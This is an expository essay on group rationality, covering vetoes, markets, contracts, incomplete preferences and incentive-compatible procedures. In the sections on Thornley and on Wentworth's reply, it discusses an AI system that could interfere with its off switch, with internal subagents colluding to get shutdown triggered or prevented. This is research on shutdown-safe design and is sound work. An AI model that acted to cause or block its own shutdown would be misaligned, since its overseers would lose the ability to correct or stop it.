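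Their example of two people choosing shirts shows how far this departs from Sen's account. Ana and Ben each have a white shirt and a blue one. Ana likes to match, and her worst outcome is white for her and blue for Ben. Ben likes to differ, and his worst outcome is both in blue. Neither knows what the other will wear, so each rules out their own worst outcome, Ana by wearing blue and Ben by wearing white. Ana would have preferred both in white, which differs from the actual outcome only in the colour of her own shirt. By Sen's condition, the group has failed to respect her choice, even though nobody interfered with her and she wore the shirt she picked.

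The same approach turns the liberal paradox into a game. Give Prude and Lewd a copy each, and let each decide whether to read it. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Prude | Lewd | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Prude reads | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Lewd reads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both read | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Whatever the other does, Prude does better by not reading and Lewd does better by reading. So only Lewd reads, and each gets 1 although both could have had 2. The group no longer has a contradictory ranking, because it doesn't need a ranking to reach an outcome. But it has missed a sure gain, just as Ana and Ben did when they could not trust each other to move on from the coast.

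A binding agreement would recover the gain. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude and Lewd agree that Prude alone will read the book, so the result that Sen found illiberal is their joint wish. Such an agreement differs from having an official give Prude the book and take it away from Lewd, even though the same person ends up reading it. Enforcing the agreement would be unpleasant, however, since someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book.

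A richer idea of freedom or of outcomes does not by itself remove the conflict. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) finds a version of it in the republican account of freedom that Philip Pettit defends. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still clash with the Pareto condition when each person describes the same events from their own perspective.

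Whether the group has a utility function depends on what it does across several choices. In the example with a single copy of the book, Lewd is away on Monday, and Prude leaves it unread. On Tuesday Prude is away, and Lewd reads it. On Wednesday a book club insists that one of them read it, and they agree on Prude. Every choice respects each person's control over their own reading and whatever the two agree on, but no utility function over who reads the book fits all three choices.

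### Promises, consent and votes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical nation in which only one citizen has the right that the nation govern itself. The others would live in a self-governing country, but only because this one person was entitled to it, and we would normally find this unacceptable.

The same is true in smaller cases. Borrowing Cleo's car with permission is different from taking it in the correct belief that Cleo would have agreed. If Ben fills in all three ballots and guesses every vote correctly, the household moves to the home it would have chosen, but it has not held a vote. Ben can predict that Ana will leave the coast, but he can't promise it on her behalf. A merged agent could reproduce all of these outcomes without any consent, vote or promise having taken place. It also could not bind itself by a promise, because whoever receives a promise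 may cancel it, and the merged agent would be both giver and receiver.

A planner could still give consent a high value in a utility function, just as Karni lets the mother in the Disney World example care about how she allocates the ticket. As with friendship, the function could rank outcomes with real consent highest, and an agent maximising it would have to ask people and wait for their answers.

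Promises also create a deeper difficulty. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have each made a promise to a friend, and each will keep it even if breaking it would lead the other two to keep theirs. Consider four situations.

| Who chooses | Result of keeping the promise | Result of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben and Cleo break theirs | Only Ana breaks hers |
| Ben | Only Ana has broken hers | Ana and Ben have broken theirs |
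| Cleo | Ana and Ben break theirs | Only Cleo breaks hers |
| Ben | Only Cleo has broken hers | Ben and Cleo have broken theirs |

In every row, the person who chooses keeps the promise. The household therefore picks "Ben and Cleo" over "only Ana", "only Ana" over "Ana and Ben", "Ana and Ben" over "only Cleo", and "only Cleo" over "Ben and Cleo". These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over lists of broken promises can fit them. If the household simply minimised the number of broken promises, Ana would break hers to save two others. Nozick made the same point about rights, arguing that an agent that aims to minimise violations may have to commit one.

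One can repair the function by giving the heaviest penalty to a promise broken by the person who is choosing. A heavier penalty for breaking one promise to save other promises is not enough, because the same difficulty returns if Ana can stop Ben and Cleo from both doing that by doing it once herself. Since the person choosing is Ana in one row and Ben in another, the household ends up with a utility function for each member. Each member can be consistent, and they need not disagree about any fact or principle.

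### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Ana can sensibly accept a dental operation that lowers her well-being by 5 units this year and raises it by 6 next year, because she gets the benefit. If the operation instead lowers Ana's well-being by 5 and raises Ben's by 6, the net gain is the same, but Ana only loses. Rawls thought utilitarians take a principle that suits one person's choices and apply it to society as if everyone's lives formed a single life. Buchanan had made a similar complaint about Arrow, but he objected to expecting consistency from a group, while Rawls objected to adding up well-being across people.

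A utilitarian can reply that adding up Ana's loss and Ben's gain doesn't imply that Ben's gain compensates her. The sum treats them as two people who count equally. Refusing the operation also leaves Ben without the larger benefit. And Harsanyi derived the sum without assuming that the group is a super-person with a life of its own.

Keba recalls that the philosopher Michael Sandel accused even Rawls's theory of violating the distinctness of persons by treating people's natural talents as a common asset.

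The utilitarian reply is a strong answer to the accusation of confusion, but it doesn't explain why Ana should accept the loss. A group can take her side and still use a single utility function. Suppose it assigns each outcome the utility of whoever is worst off in it, and then maximises the expected value of that number. The group then satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and will not trade Ana's 5 for Ben's 6 if she is already the worse off. But when outcomes are uncertain, it can reject an option that every member prefers. Suppose a coin toss gives 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, or the reverse. Each expects 5, so both prefer the toss to a certain 2 each. But somebody always gets 0, so the group values the toss at 0 and chooses the certain 2.

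The separateness of persons therefore counts against the weighted sum, but anyone willing to overrule a unanimous wish to gamble can still use another utility function. Friendship, conversation, consent and voting count against having one chooser, because a utility function can rank them but only several people can bring them about.

Control over one's own moves is the only idea here that rules out representing the group by one function, and only under two conditions. First, the description of an outcome must leave out whose choice it was. If it includes that, some function will always fit, though it may be little more than a record of who was entitled to decide what. Second, the members must not trade their control away. In Prude and Lewd's numbers for Monday and Tuesday, if Prude agrees to read on Monday, Prude loses 1 and Lewd gains 2. If Lewd agrees not to read on Tuesday, Lewd loses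 1 and Prude gains 2. With both agreements, each gains 1 overall, and everything they do, including Wednesday's choice, now fits the plain sum, which ranks Prude reading first, nobody reading second and Lewd reading last.

Members who care only about who reads the book have every reason to make that trade if they can trust each other. If they also care about deciding for themselves, they may turn it down without forgoing anything they consider a gain. A ranking of who reads what can't represent their preferences because it leaves out who makes the decision.

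## Markets and committees that cannot be exploited yet have no utility function

Ana and Ben's vetoes protect them from exploitation but leave them without a joint utility function. In 2019 Wentworth argued that this combination is common and that markets are its most important case. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell took back part of that argument. They now think that members with vetoes have a reason to sign contracts that give their group a utility function. Others have replied that a chooser can avoid waste without a utility function.

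### Committees with vetoes

Suppose an agent has a finite number of options, and no series of swaps it would accept leads back to the option it started with. Wentworth argued that such an agent behaves exactly like a committee in which every member has a veto.

1. Since there are no loops, we can list the options from worst to best so that every swap the agent would accept moves up the list.
2. If the agent would not get from x to y or from y to x, even in several steps, then one such list puts x higher and another puts y higher.
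3. Each list becomes the ranking of one member. Where the agent has a preference, all the members share it. Where it has none, some member objects to a swap in either direction.

The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of lists that will do this. A complete ranking has an order dimension of one. Ana and Ben accept only one swap, from town to the hills, and their joint preferences have an order dimension of two.

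Some preferences require a larger committee. Suppose three villages each have a flat and a cottage to let. A committee will swap any flat for a cottage in a different village but will accept no other swaps. For each village, some member must prefer the flat to the cottage there, or the committee would accept that swap too. No member can have this preference in two villages. Someone who had it in both Ashby and Barton would prefer Ashby's flat to Ashby's cottage, Ashby's cottage to Barton's flat, Barton's flat to Barton's cottage, and Barton's cottage to Ashby's flat, which is a cycle. The committee therefore needs three members, and with a hundred villages it would need a hundred.

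A single list can fit all of the couple's shared preferences and still fail to predict their choices. A list that ranks the hills first, the coast second and town last is consistent with everything Ana and Ben agree on. But it predicts that they would move from town to the coast, and Ben would veto that. On Wentworth's account, the couple has no hidden preference between town and the coast; they prefer to stay where they are.

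The members in this construction needn't correspond to actual people. If ten relatives moved in with Ana and Ben and each got a veto, two imaginary members could still reproduce the household's choices among three homes. The order dimension gives only a minimum number of separate aims, and the real number may be much larger. The argument covers only choices without uncertainty, and Wentworth left the general case open.

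### Hidden wealth

A group can also look inconsistent because an observer can't see everything that affects its choices. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences form a loop if we consider only the cities, but not if we treat "New York, by way of Washington" and "New York, by way of Philadelphia" as different options. Nobody can swap one of these for the other, so the traveller has no preference between them.

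In a market, the hidden information is who owns what. For example, a market might have two traders, Alice and Bob, and two goods, peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is (2/3)ln p + (1/3)ln m and Bob's is (1/3)ln p + (2/3)ln m. With these utilities, each trader keeps a fixed share of their wealth in each good. Alice keeps two-thirds of hers in peppers, and Bob keeps one-third of his. If a mushroom costs 3 peppers, Alice therefore holds 6 peppers for every mushroom, and Bob holds 1.5. An outsider then offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

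| Who owns nearly everything | Price of a mushroom | Stock before the trade | Stock after the trade | Change in the owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 peppers | 120,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 180,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | +0.04 |
| Bob | 3 peppers | 30,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 90,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | −0.10 |
| Bob | 12 peppers | 120,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 180,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | −0.33 |

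Alice's market accepts the offer. Bob's market refuses it at the same price of 3 peppers, because Bob would gladly sell some mushrooms at twice their usual price but won't sell half of them. So we can't predict what a market will do from the price alone. The two markets' different stocks don't explain their choices either. In the last row, Bob has exactly the stock that Alice had, and the market still refuses, so a single agent's utility function over total stocks can't fit both markets.

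Alice and Bob never give their wealth away, so the market won't make a trade just to change how wealth is distributed between them. But trade with outsiders changes who is rich. If a visitor sells peppers cheaply, whoever reaches the visitor first gains. The market may hold the same total stock either way, but its later choices will depend on who bought the peppers.

### Representative agents

Economists have long asked when a population buys what a single consumer with the same total income would buy. They call that consumer a representative agent. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a positive representative, whose preferences only reproduce what the population buys, from a normative one, whose preferences also measure how well off the population is.

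In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when a normative representative exists for every possible distribution of income. Everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, however rich or poor they are. If we graph how each person's purchases grow with income, the lines must be straight and parallel. When a mushroom trades for 3 peppers, Alice's and Bob's lines are straight but not parallel, because as they get richer, Alice buys 6 more peppers for each extra mushroom and Bob buys 1.5. If wealth passes from Bob to Alice, market demand for peppers rises, even though prices and total wealth haven't changed.

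In *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2023) judge that a representative in Gorman's sense almost never exists. One exception is a population whose members all have the same homothetic preferences, meaning that someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything.

The answer changes if the representative may depend on how income is distributed. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that a population with homothetic preferences always has such a representative, even if its members' tastes differ. Alice and Bob have homothetic preferences, and if Alice has a share a of their total income, together they spend a share (1 + a)/3 of it on peppers. With equal incomes, they buy what a single consumer with utility (1/2)ln p + (1/2)ln m would buy. If Alice has 90% of the income, their representative spends 63% on peppers. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev extend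 this kind of averaging to all homothetic preferences. They also find that the representative's utility gives the most pessimistic estimate of how much the population gains when prices change.

Eisenberg's result assumes fixed incomes. If Alice sells peppers for a living and Bob sells mushrooms, a rise in the price of peppers makes Alice richer, and the consumer who represented the market last week no longer does. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu found that when people earn their money by selling what they own, total demand can follow almost any pattern, even if every individual is consistent.

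Jackson and Yariv (2020) find in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a single agent's utility for the total can equal a weighted average of people's utilities for their own shares only if those utilities are linear. With square-root utilities, for example, ten cakes give more total utility when two people share them than when one person has them all, so no function of the total number of cakes can fit both cases.

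A market can act as a single agent when someone keeps redistributing wealth among its members. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) shows that a representative consumer exists quite generally if an efficient rule for dividing goods determines people's incomes. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev recall similar results about households whose members pool their income and divide it to maximise the household's welfare. In textbook economics, complete markets, where people can insure against every possible event, also have a representative consumer, although the weights on people's utilities then depend on who was rich at the start. These results suggest that a market lacks a utility function because its members have not made some of the agreements they could make.

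### Contracts that complete a group's preferences

Soares makes this the main argument against Wentworth's original view. Suppose a market of Alice and Bob receives two offers:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

If each trader has a veto, Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second. But accepting both would give Alice 2 more peppers and leave Bob where he was. Alice can then give Bob one, so each ends up with one more. Soares thinks traders who want peppers will find a way to do this.

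Wentworth pointed out that the deal needs a payment outside the market's usual prices. Soares replied that capable traders would try hard to make such payments possible, and could sometimes do without them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a fair coin flip will decide which of two offers they get. One offer gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50, but whoever loses the dollar must still honour the agreement.

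Wentworth and Lorell turned the idea into a general argument, with themselves as the committee. John and David have to share a pizza. They start with plain cheese and receive three offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. The table shows their utilities and their chances of ending up with each pizza if every offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage.

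| | David's utility | John's utility | Chance without a contract | Chance with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Ana and Ben are stuck in the same way, with town corresponding to mushroom, the coast to anchovy and the hills to pepperoni.

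Under the contract, John gives up one veto and David gives up the other. If both gave up their vetoes outright, David would gain much less than John, and he could end up worse off if pepperoni came up more often. So they use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up.

1. If only John gives up a veto, the chance of ending up with anchovy rises from 9/64 to 13/64.
2. If David gives up the other veto as well, it falls to 7/64.
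3. If John always gives up his veto, and David gives up the other with a probability of 2/3, the chance of anchovy is 1/3 × 13/64 + 2/3 × 7/64 = 9/64, the same as before.

This contract's only effect is to turn a 3/64 chance of mushroom into a 3/64 chance of pepperoni, which raises each person's expected utility from about 3.23 to about 3.28.

The same method works whenever a group prefers B to A and cannot rank C against either of them. The lottery keeps the chance of C constant and shifts some probability from A to B. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences that contain three such options strongly incomplete. They prove that preferences that are not strongly incomplete fit a utility function that gives unranked options equal utility. When David keeps his veto, for example, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked, but a function that gives them equal utility fits every swap the pair will accept.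 So if members keep signing contracts until no further contract would help them all, the group ends up with a utility function.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell point out themselves.

The contract has to be binding, because once the pair has an anchovy pizza, David would like his old veto back. The gain therefore depends on whether John can trust David to go through with the swap.

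John and David must also agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, although their disagreement would give them other reasons to bet.

The vetoes are also short-sighted, because John and David reject any pizza worse than the one they have, even if they could later trade it for a better one. Yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract. This combination makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the rules for choosers who can't look ahead. Members who can look ahead might accept a mushroom pizza because they expect to meet vegetarians who will swap sausage for it. The mushroom pizza would become less valuable to them as the remaining offers ran out, so the contract would have to specify a plan instead of one fixed ranking.

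Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have representative agents, "why ain't you rich yet?", because anyone who arranged a contract that benefits everyone could charge a fee for it. But nobody has collected this fee for the market as a whole, so such contracts are probably too costly to write or enforce. Soares grants that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, and expects this to change only with more capable agents. Wentworth's example of a system that won't change is the body, where the pancreas and the thalamus will not exchange side payments of energy.

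### Avoiding waste without completing preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the short-sighted vetoes cause the waste in the pizza example, and that the gaps in the preferences are harmless. Thornley is interested in such gaps because an AI system with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later might have no reason to interfere with its off switch. But if gaps always led to waste, a capable system would probably get rid of them.

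Suppose one agent has both John's and David's utility functions, holds a mushroom pizza, and knows it can swap that pizza for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Under Thornley's rule, the agent compares whole series of trades. It rules out any series if another available series is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one, and it may choose any of the rest. The agent therefore won't keep the mushroom pizza, because pepperoni is better by both functions. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. So it avoids a needless loss even though it has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

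Thornley also argues that the theorems usually cited against gaps don't apply to them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about waste or exploitation. Another theorem does show that an agent avoids dominated plans only if it maximises expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

The money pumps in Gustafsson's book are a more serious challenge. Imagine a tenant who can't rank a flat in town against a cottage on the coast, and for whom a few dollars don't settle the matter. The tenant has the flat, and a landlord makes four offers in turn:

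1. Keep the flat for good, for $1.
2. Keep the flat for good, for $2.
3. Take the cottage for nothing.
4. Choose between keeping the flat for nothing and taking the cottage for $1.

At the last offer, the tenant might choose either home. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for the cottage and can't lead to anything the tenant prefers to a free cottage, so a cautious tenant accepts it. The second offer is then a choice between the flat for $2 and the cottage for free, and the tenant might choose either because they can't rank them. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the flat and can't lead to anything the tenant prefers to the flat for $1, so the cautious tenant accepts it and pays $1 for a flat that was available for free.

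A tenant who followed Thornley's rule would refuse everything and keep the flat, or take the free cottage. Gustafsson's argument assumes that the tenant's choice at each offer depends only on the options still open, so offers turned down earlier don't matter and the tenant can't count on past plans to guide later choices. Thornley's rule violates this assumption, but it never makes the tenant choose something worse by the tenant's own preferences. It is therefore hard to see why a tenant with gaps in their preferences shouldn't use a plan to decide between options those preferences don't rank.

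*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* generalizes this reply. Petersen begins with a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), under which an agent discards every option that is worse than some other, and then every option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Suppose an agent prefers z to x, finds x and y equally good, and can't compare y with z. Bradley's rule discards x and then y, leaving z. The rule always leaves at least one option as long as the agent's preferences contain no loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better, even if those preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

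Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At each step the agent finds the plans that are acceptable from there on, and picks any that was not worse than another of them from an earlier point of view. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another one available at the start. This holds whether the agent makes a new plan at every step, predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, or sticks to its original plan. When outcomes are uncertain, the result for an agent that keeps making new plans also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent would do after it. Bradley's original rule isn't sufficient for an agent that works backwards, because it compares options at one step without taking into account what earlier steps offered.

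### Whether the gaps close in practice

Wentworth is not convinced that such an agent keeps the gaps in its preferences in any way that matters. In his view, as soon as the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit that plan, so Dynamic Strong Maximality only moves the completion of its preferences to the beginning.

Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. Given the same choice tomorrow, it might go to the water. A utility function that ranked hay above water would wrongly rule this out. One that ranked them equally would also be wrong, because it would predict that the mule would always choose the water if the bucket were slightly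 bigger.

Each side is right about a different kind of evidence. Whatever journey the mule makes, some utility maximiser could have made the same one, so an observer can explain a single journey without assuming gaps in the mule's preferences. But the observer needs those gaps to work out what the mule would do if it faced the choice again.

Unexpected options can remove an agent's freedom to choose between options it can't rank. Suppose the tenant keeps the flat and turns down a large cottage, and a smaller cottage then comes on the market. The tenant can't rank the flat against the small cottage, but an extended version of Petersen's rule forbids moving there because the tenant would end up with something worse than the large cottage. Petersen proves that this loss of freedom has a limit if preferences are transitive and no chance events intervene. If the options divide into classes, so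 that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, however many new options appear. With flats and cottages as the two classes, the tenant could always choose freely between the best flat and the best cottage.

Wentworth also doubts that small, fully known sequences of offers model the world well, since real agents seldom know which trades they will meet. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery. Critics then say that someone who can't rank being an accountant against being a musician should still prefer a gamble between being a musician and being a better-paid accountant to being an accountant for certain, because each result of the gamble is either better than the certain career or unranked against it. Thornley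 rejects this principle because it leads to a cycle. Under it, being a musician is better than a coin toss between being a worse-paid musician and a better-paid accountant, which is better than being an accountant, which is better than a coin toss between being a worse-paid accountant and a better-paid musician, which is better than being a musician.

### From one agent to several

Petersen's theorems are about a single agent, and a group that follows the same rule can leave one of its members worse off. Suppose Ana and Ben follow Dynamic Strong Maximality together, and can move from town to the coast and from there to the hills. Both prefer the hills to town, so the rule forbids staying in town. But it allows them to stop at the coast, because no available plan is better for both of them. A single agent would have no complaint about stopping there, but Ben would, because he likes the coast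 less than town.

His veto protected him from this, so he has no reason to accept the rule unless it also guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than at the start. With that guarantee, the hills are the only choice left.

In other cases, several plans remain. A single agent can pick one arbitrarily, since it doesn't mind which it gets. Ana and Ben will usually want different ones, and Soares concedes that no one can tell from their utility functions alone which is fair.

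Members may also bargain with each other, which a single agent with gaps can't do. Wentworth models Thornley's AI system as two members, one of whom cares only about what happens if someone presses the off switch, and the other only about what happens if nobody does. Like John and David, they could both gain from a contract. The system might then try to get the switch pressed when that suits one member very well, and prevent it when that suits the other, which is the interference Thornley wants to avoid. Petersen replies that the theorems don't involve separate members, but agrees that such collusion would be the main obstacle to building an agent with gaps out of several agents without gaps.

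If Ana and Ben bind themselves to an amended rule, they can take every sure gain they foresee without ever adopting a joint ranking. An observer will still find it hard to tell them from one agent, because if they agree on the odds and can draw lots, some merged agent would have chosen the same efficient plan. Unlike that agent, they could equally well have chosen other plans, which would have fitted different weights on their preferences.

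It can also show when something unexpected happens. If Ana and Ben agree on a home this year and then bargain again over a holiday they hadn't thought of, they may give each other different weights the second time. They have missed a sure gain, but only if a joint plan that neither had thought of counts as available.

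## Whether separate agents can build a joint agent that they trust

A merged agent with the right weights could carry out an efficient plan for Ana and Ben, but they would have to know each other's utilities to build it and then give it control. In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, argued that these difficulties should change our idea of what a rational group looks like. In his view, called coalitional agency, members who can't guarantee each other's honesty should agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each member does best by being honest and following the rules. He also argues that each member should keep some power.

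### Why members would keep some power

In general, the only way to find out Ana's utilities is to ask her, and she could lie. She could multiply all her numbers by ten so that the coast comes first in the plain sum, and nobody could detect the lie from her choices.

The merged agent that buys only the cheaper flavour of cake gives its members other reasons to cheat. Before the merger, each can argue for a larger weight by exaggerating how expensive their own flavour will be. Afterwards, whoever likes the expensive flavour gets no cake and has a strong reason to pull out. Outsiders can also interfere. In a case like one of Ngo's, a friend of Ana offers the couple cheap cakes on condition that Ana eats them, and the merged agent spends both Ana's and Ben's money on them.

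Who controls the joint agent is a separate problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each make some of the household's decisions and can't always consult each other first. Ana books a removal van for Saturday, while Ben promises to spend that day with his sister. They would avoid such clashes if Ana decided everything and gave Ben's utility its agreed weight. But once she had that power, nothing would force her to keep counting his utility, so Ben would rather keep some decisions for himself and accept occasional clashes. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

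He concludes that reaching the Pareto frontier is the wrong test of rationality for members who can only build their group from one another's decisions. The dispute is again about which plans count as available, since Ben can't rely on Ana to hold all the power and use it fairly.

Ngo also wants members to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. To settle outcomes in advance, Ana and Ben would have to list every choice they might face, whereas a procedure also covers choices they never thought of. In the best-known example, "I cut, you choose", Ana cuts a cake in two and Ben takes the piece he prefers. Each can guarantee themselves at least half the cake by their own standards, though neither knows what the other likes. Under other simple procedures, members divide up decisions by type, draw lots for who decides, vote between two options, or let one member choose which of the others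 will decide.

### Markets, auctions and ballots

Ngo's fuller proposal starts with a single mind. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes the brain as a stack of layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. When parts of the mind make conflicting predictions, the standard approach averages them, giving more weight to the more confident parts.

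Ngo objects that averaging rewards dishonesty. Suppose a household uses the plain average of its members' forecasts. Ana thinks rain is 60% likely and expects Ben to say 20%. If she is honest, the average will be 40%, but if she says 100%, it will be 60%, the figure she believes. Ngo would replace averaging with a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for plans and votes for values.

In a prediction market, members trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. They buy when the price is below the probability they assign to the event and sell when it is above. The price serves as the group's probability. If a share in rain and a share in dry weather together cost 95 cents, anyone can buy both and make a guaranteed 5 cents, so traders have a reason to correct inconsistent prices.

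Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 each and still put the chance of rain at 90% and 10%. Each spends a fraction of their money equal to their probability of rain on shares that pay $1 if it rains, and the rest on shares that pay $1 if it stays dry. This is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their money. Both kinds of share settle at 50 cents. If it rains, Ana has $180 and Ben has $20, so Ana will have nine times as much influence as Ben on the next price. Her weight relative to Ben's grew by the same factor in Critch's machine. Ngo takes Critch's result as a sign that bargaining members would choose something like a prediction market.

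The market's prices reflect what traders believe only if traders care about nothing except their winnings. If the couple will move to the coast only when the market price implies more than a 60% chance of a dry summer, Ana, who wants to move, may buy dry-summer shares she considers overpriced because pushing up the price makes the move more likely.

Ngo thinks markets are also the wrong tool for choosing plans. Someone can profit by predicting just one part of the couple's move, such as the signing of the lease, but someone who wants the move to happen has to coordinate every part, since a lease is little use without a van. He would therefore auction the right to carry out a whole plan, and the winning member would collect the reward it earns. If the group instead picked the plan with the highest promised value, members would exaggerate, but a bidder who has to pay won't offer more than they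 expect to receive. The idea comes from a theory of bounded rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer.

A reader of Ngo's proposal objected that a member might overbid to mislead the others and profit later. Bidders may also have private reasons to want a plan. Suppose Ana's plan would earn a reward of $50, and living by the sea is worth another $100 to her. She can bid $120 and beat Ben's plan, which would earn $110. Ana pays to get her way, but the auction no longer picks the plan that best serves the group's agreed goals.

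A prediction market can't choose those goals, because no event will ever settle whether the sea is better than the mountains, and so bets on that question could never pay out. Ngo suggests a vote by random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for an imaginary parliament of moral theories. Each member writes down a favourite option, and the group draws one ballot at random and follows it. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

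A random ballot gives members no reason to lie, because a member's ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then the member gets the option it names. Ordinary voting rules can reward lying. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each vote for one home, and Ana's choice wins if all three votes differ. If everyone is honest, they move to the coast, which Ben likes least. If Ben votes for town instead of the hills, he and Cleo outvote Ana, and he gets his second choice. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule works from rankings, leaves nothing to chance and can select any of at least three options, then either it has a dictator or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

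Gibbard showed in 1977 that letting a voting rule use chance helps only a little. Suppose there are three or more options, no voter can ever gain by lying, and the rule never picks an option when everyone prefers another. Then the rule must choose a member by lot and follow that member's ballot. So a group that insists on honest voting has hardly any alternative to this random ballot, which has faults of its own.

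| | Sea | Lake | Mountains | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

If both vote honestly, they have an even chance of the sea or the mountains, worth an average of 7 to each. Both would prefer the lake, which is worth 8. Ngo expects pairs of members to notice this and move both their votes to the compromise, then make similar deals with other pairs, so that small coalitions join into larger ones. But the deal is not incentive-compatible. If Ben writes "lake" and Ana secretly writes "sea", she has an even chance of 10 or 8, an average of 9, and Ben's average falls to 6.

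Ngo acknowledges that deals also invite threats. Ben could announce that he will write "desert" unless Ana agrees to the mountains. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she has an even chance of 10 or −4, which averages 3. The mountains are worth 4 to her, so she gives in.

Together, the three parts form a group whose beliefs are the prices in its market and whose goals are the result of its vote. A random ballot produces a set of probabilities, and Ngo suggests judging plans by how closely their outcomes match those probabilities. But if Ana votes honestly for the sea and Ben for the mountains, a plan to toss a coin between the two matches perfectly, and the lake scores badly even though both prefer it to the coin toss.

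Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would in many cases converge on something like this arrangement. Nobody has proved it. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative, and a paper he later co-wrote on pooling members' beliefs doesn't settle the question. One critic also objected that incentive compatibility rules out very little. By the revelation principle, any procedure in which members scheme can be turned into one in which they report their true preferences and the procedure makes the moves they would have made. The honest version has the same results as the original, so it loses any gains that the scheming would have wasted.

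### The price of distrust

The revelation principle makes it possible to calculate the best result that any procedure, including haggling, could achieve. Suppose Ana and Ben live on the coast, and Ben would pay Ana to move to the hills. The move's value to Ben and its cost to Ana are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000 a month. Each person knows only their own figure. Ideally, they would move whenever Ben's figure is higher than Ana's.

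In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure achieves this if either side can refuse to take part and no outsider adds money. In this case, the reason comes down to arithmetic:

1. Ben can always pretend that the move is worth less to him than it is, in the hope of paying less. To make honesty his best policy, the procedure has to leave him part of the gain. If the couple move whenever his figure is higher, his part must average at least $167 a month.
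2. Ana can exaggerate her cost in the same way, so her part must also average at least $167.
3. The whole gain from moving at the right times averages only $167. There isn't enough to pay both of them for being honest.

The best solution is to move less often. If they move only when Ben's figure is at least $250 higher than Ana's, each needs to keep an average of only about $70. The total gain is then about $141, which just covers both amounts. Ben could pay Ana a third of the sum of the two figures, plus $167. If his figure is $800 and hers is $400, they move and he pays her $567. If his figure is $600 and hers is still $400, they stay on the coast, even though moving would have gained them $200.

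This procedure captures 27/32 of the possible gains on average, or about 84%, and no honest procedure does better in this example. The couple pass up seven out of every sixteen moves worth making, but these are the moves with the least to gain. The loss depends on how uncertain they are. If both knew that Ben's figure was above $600 and Ana's was below $400, a fixed payment of $500 would work every time.

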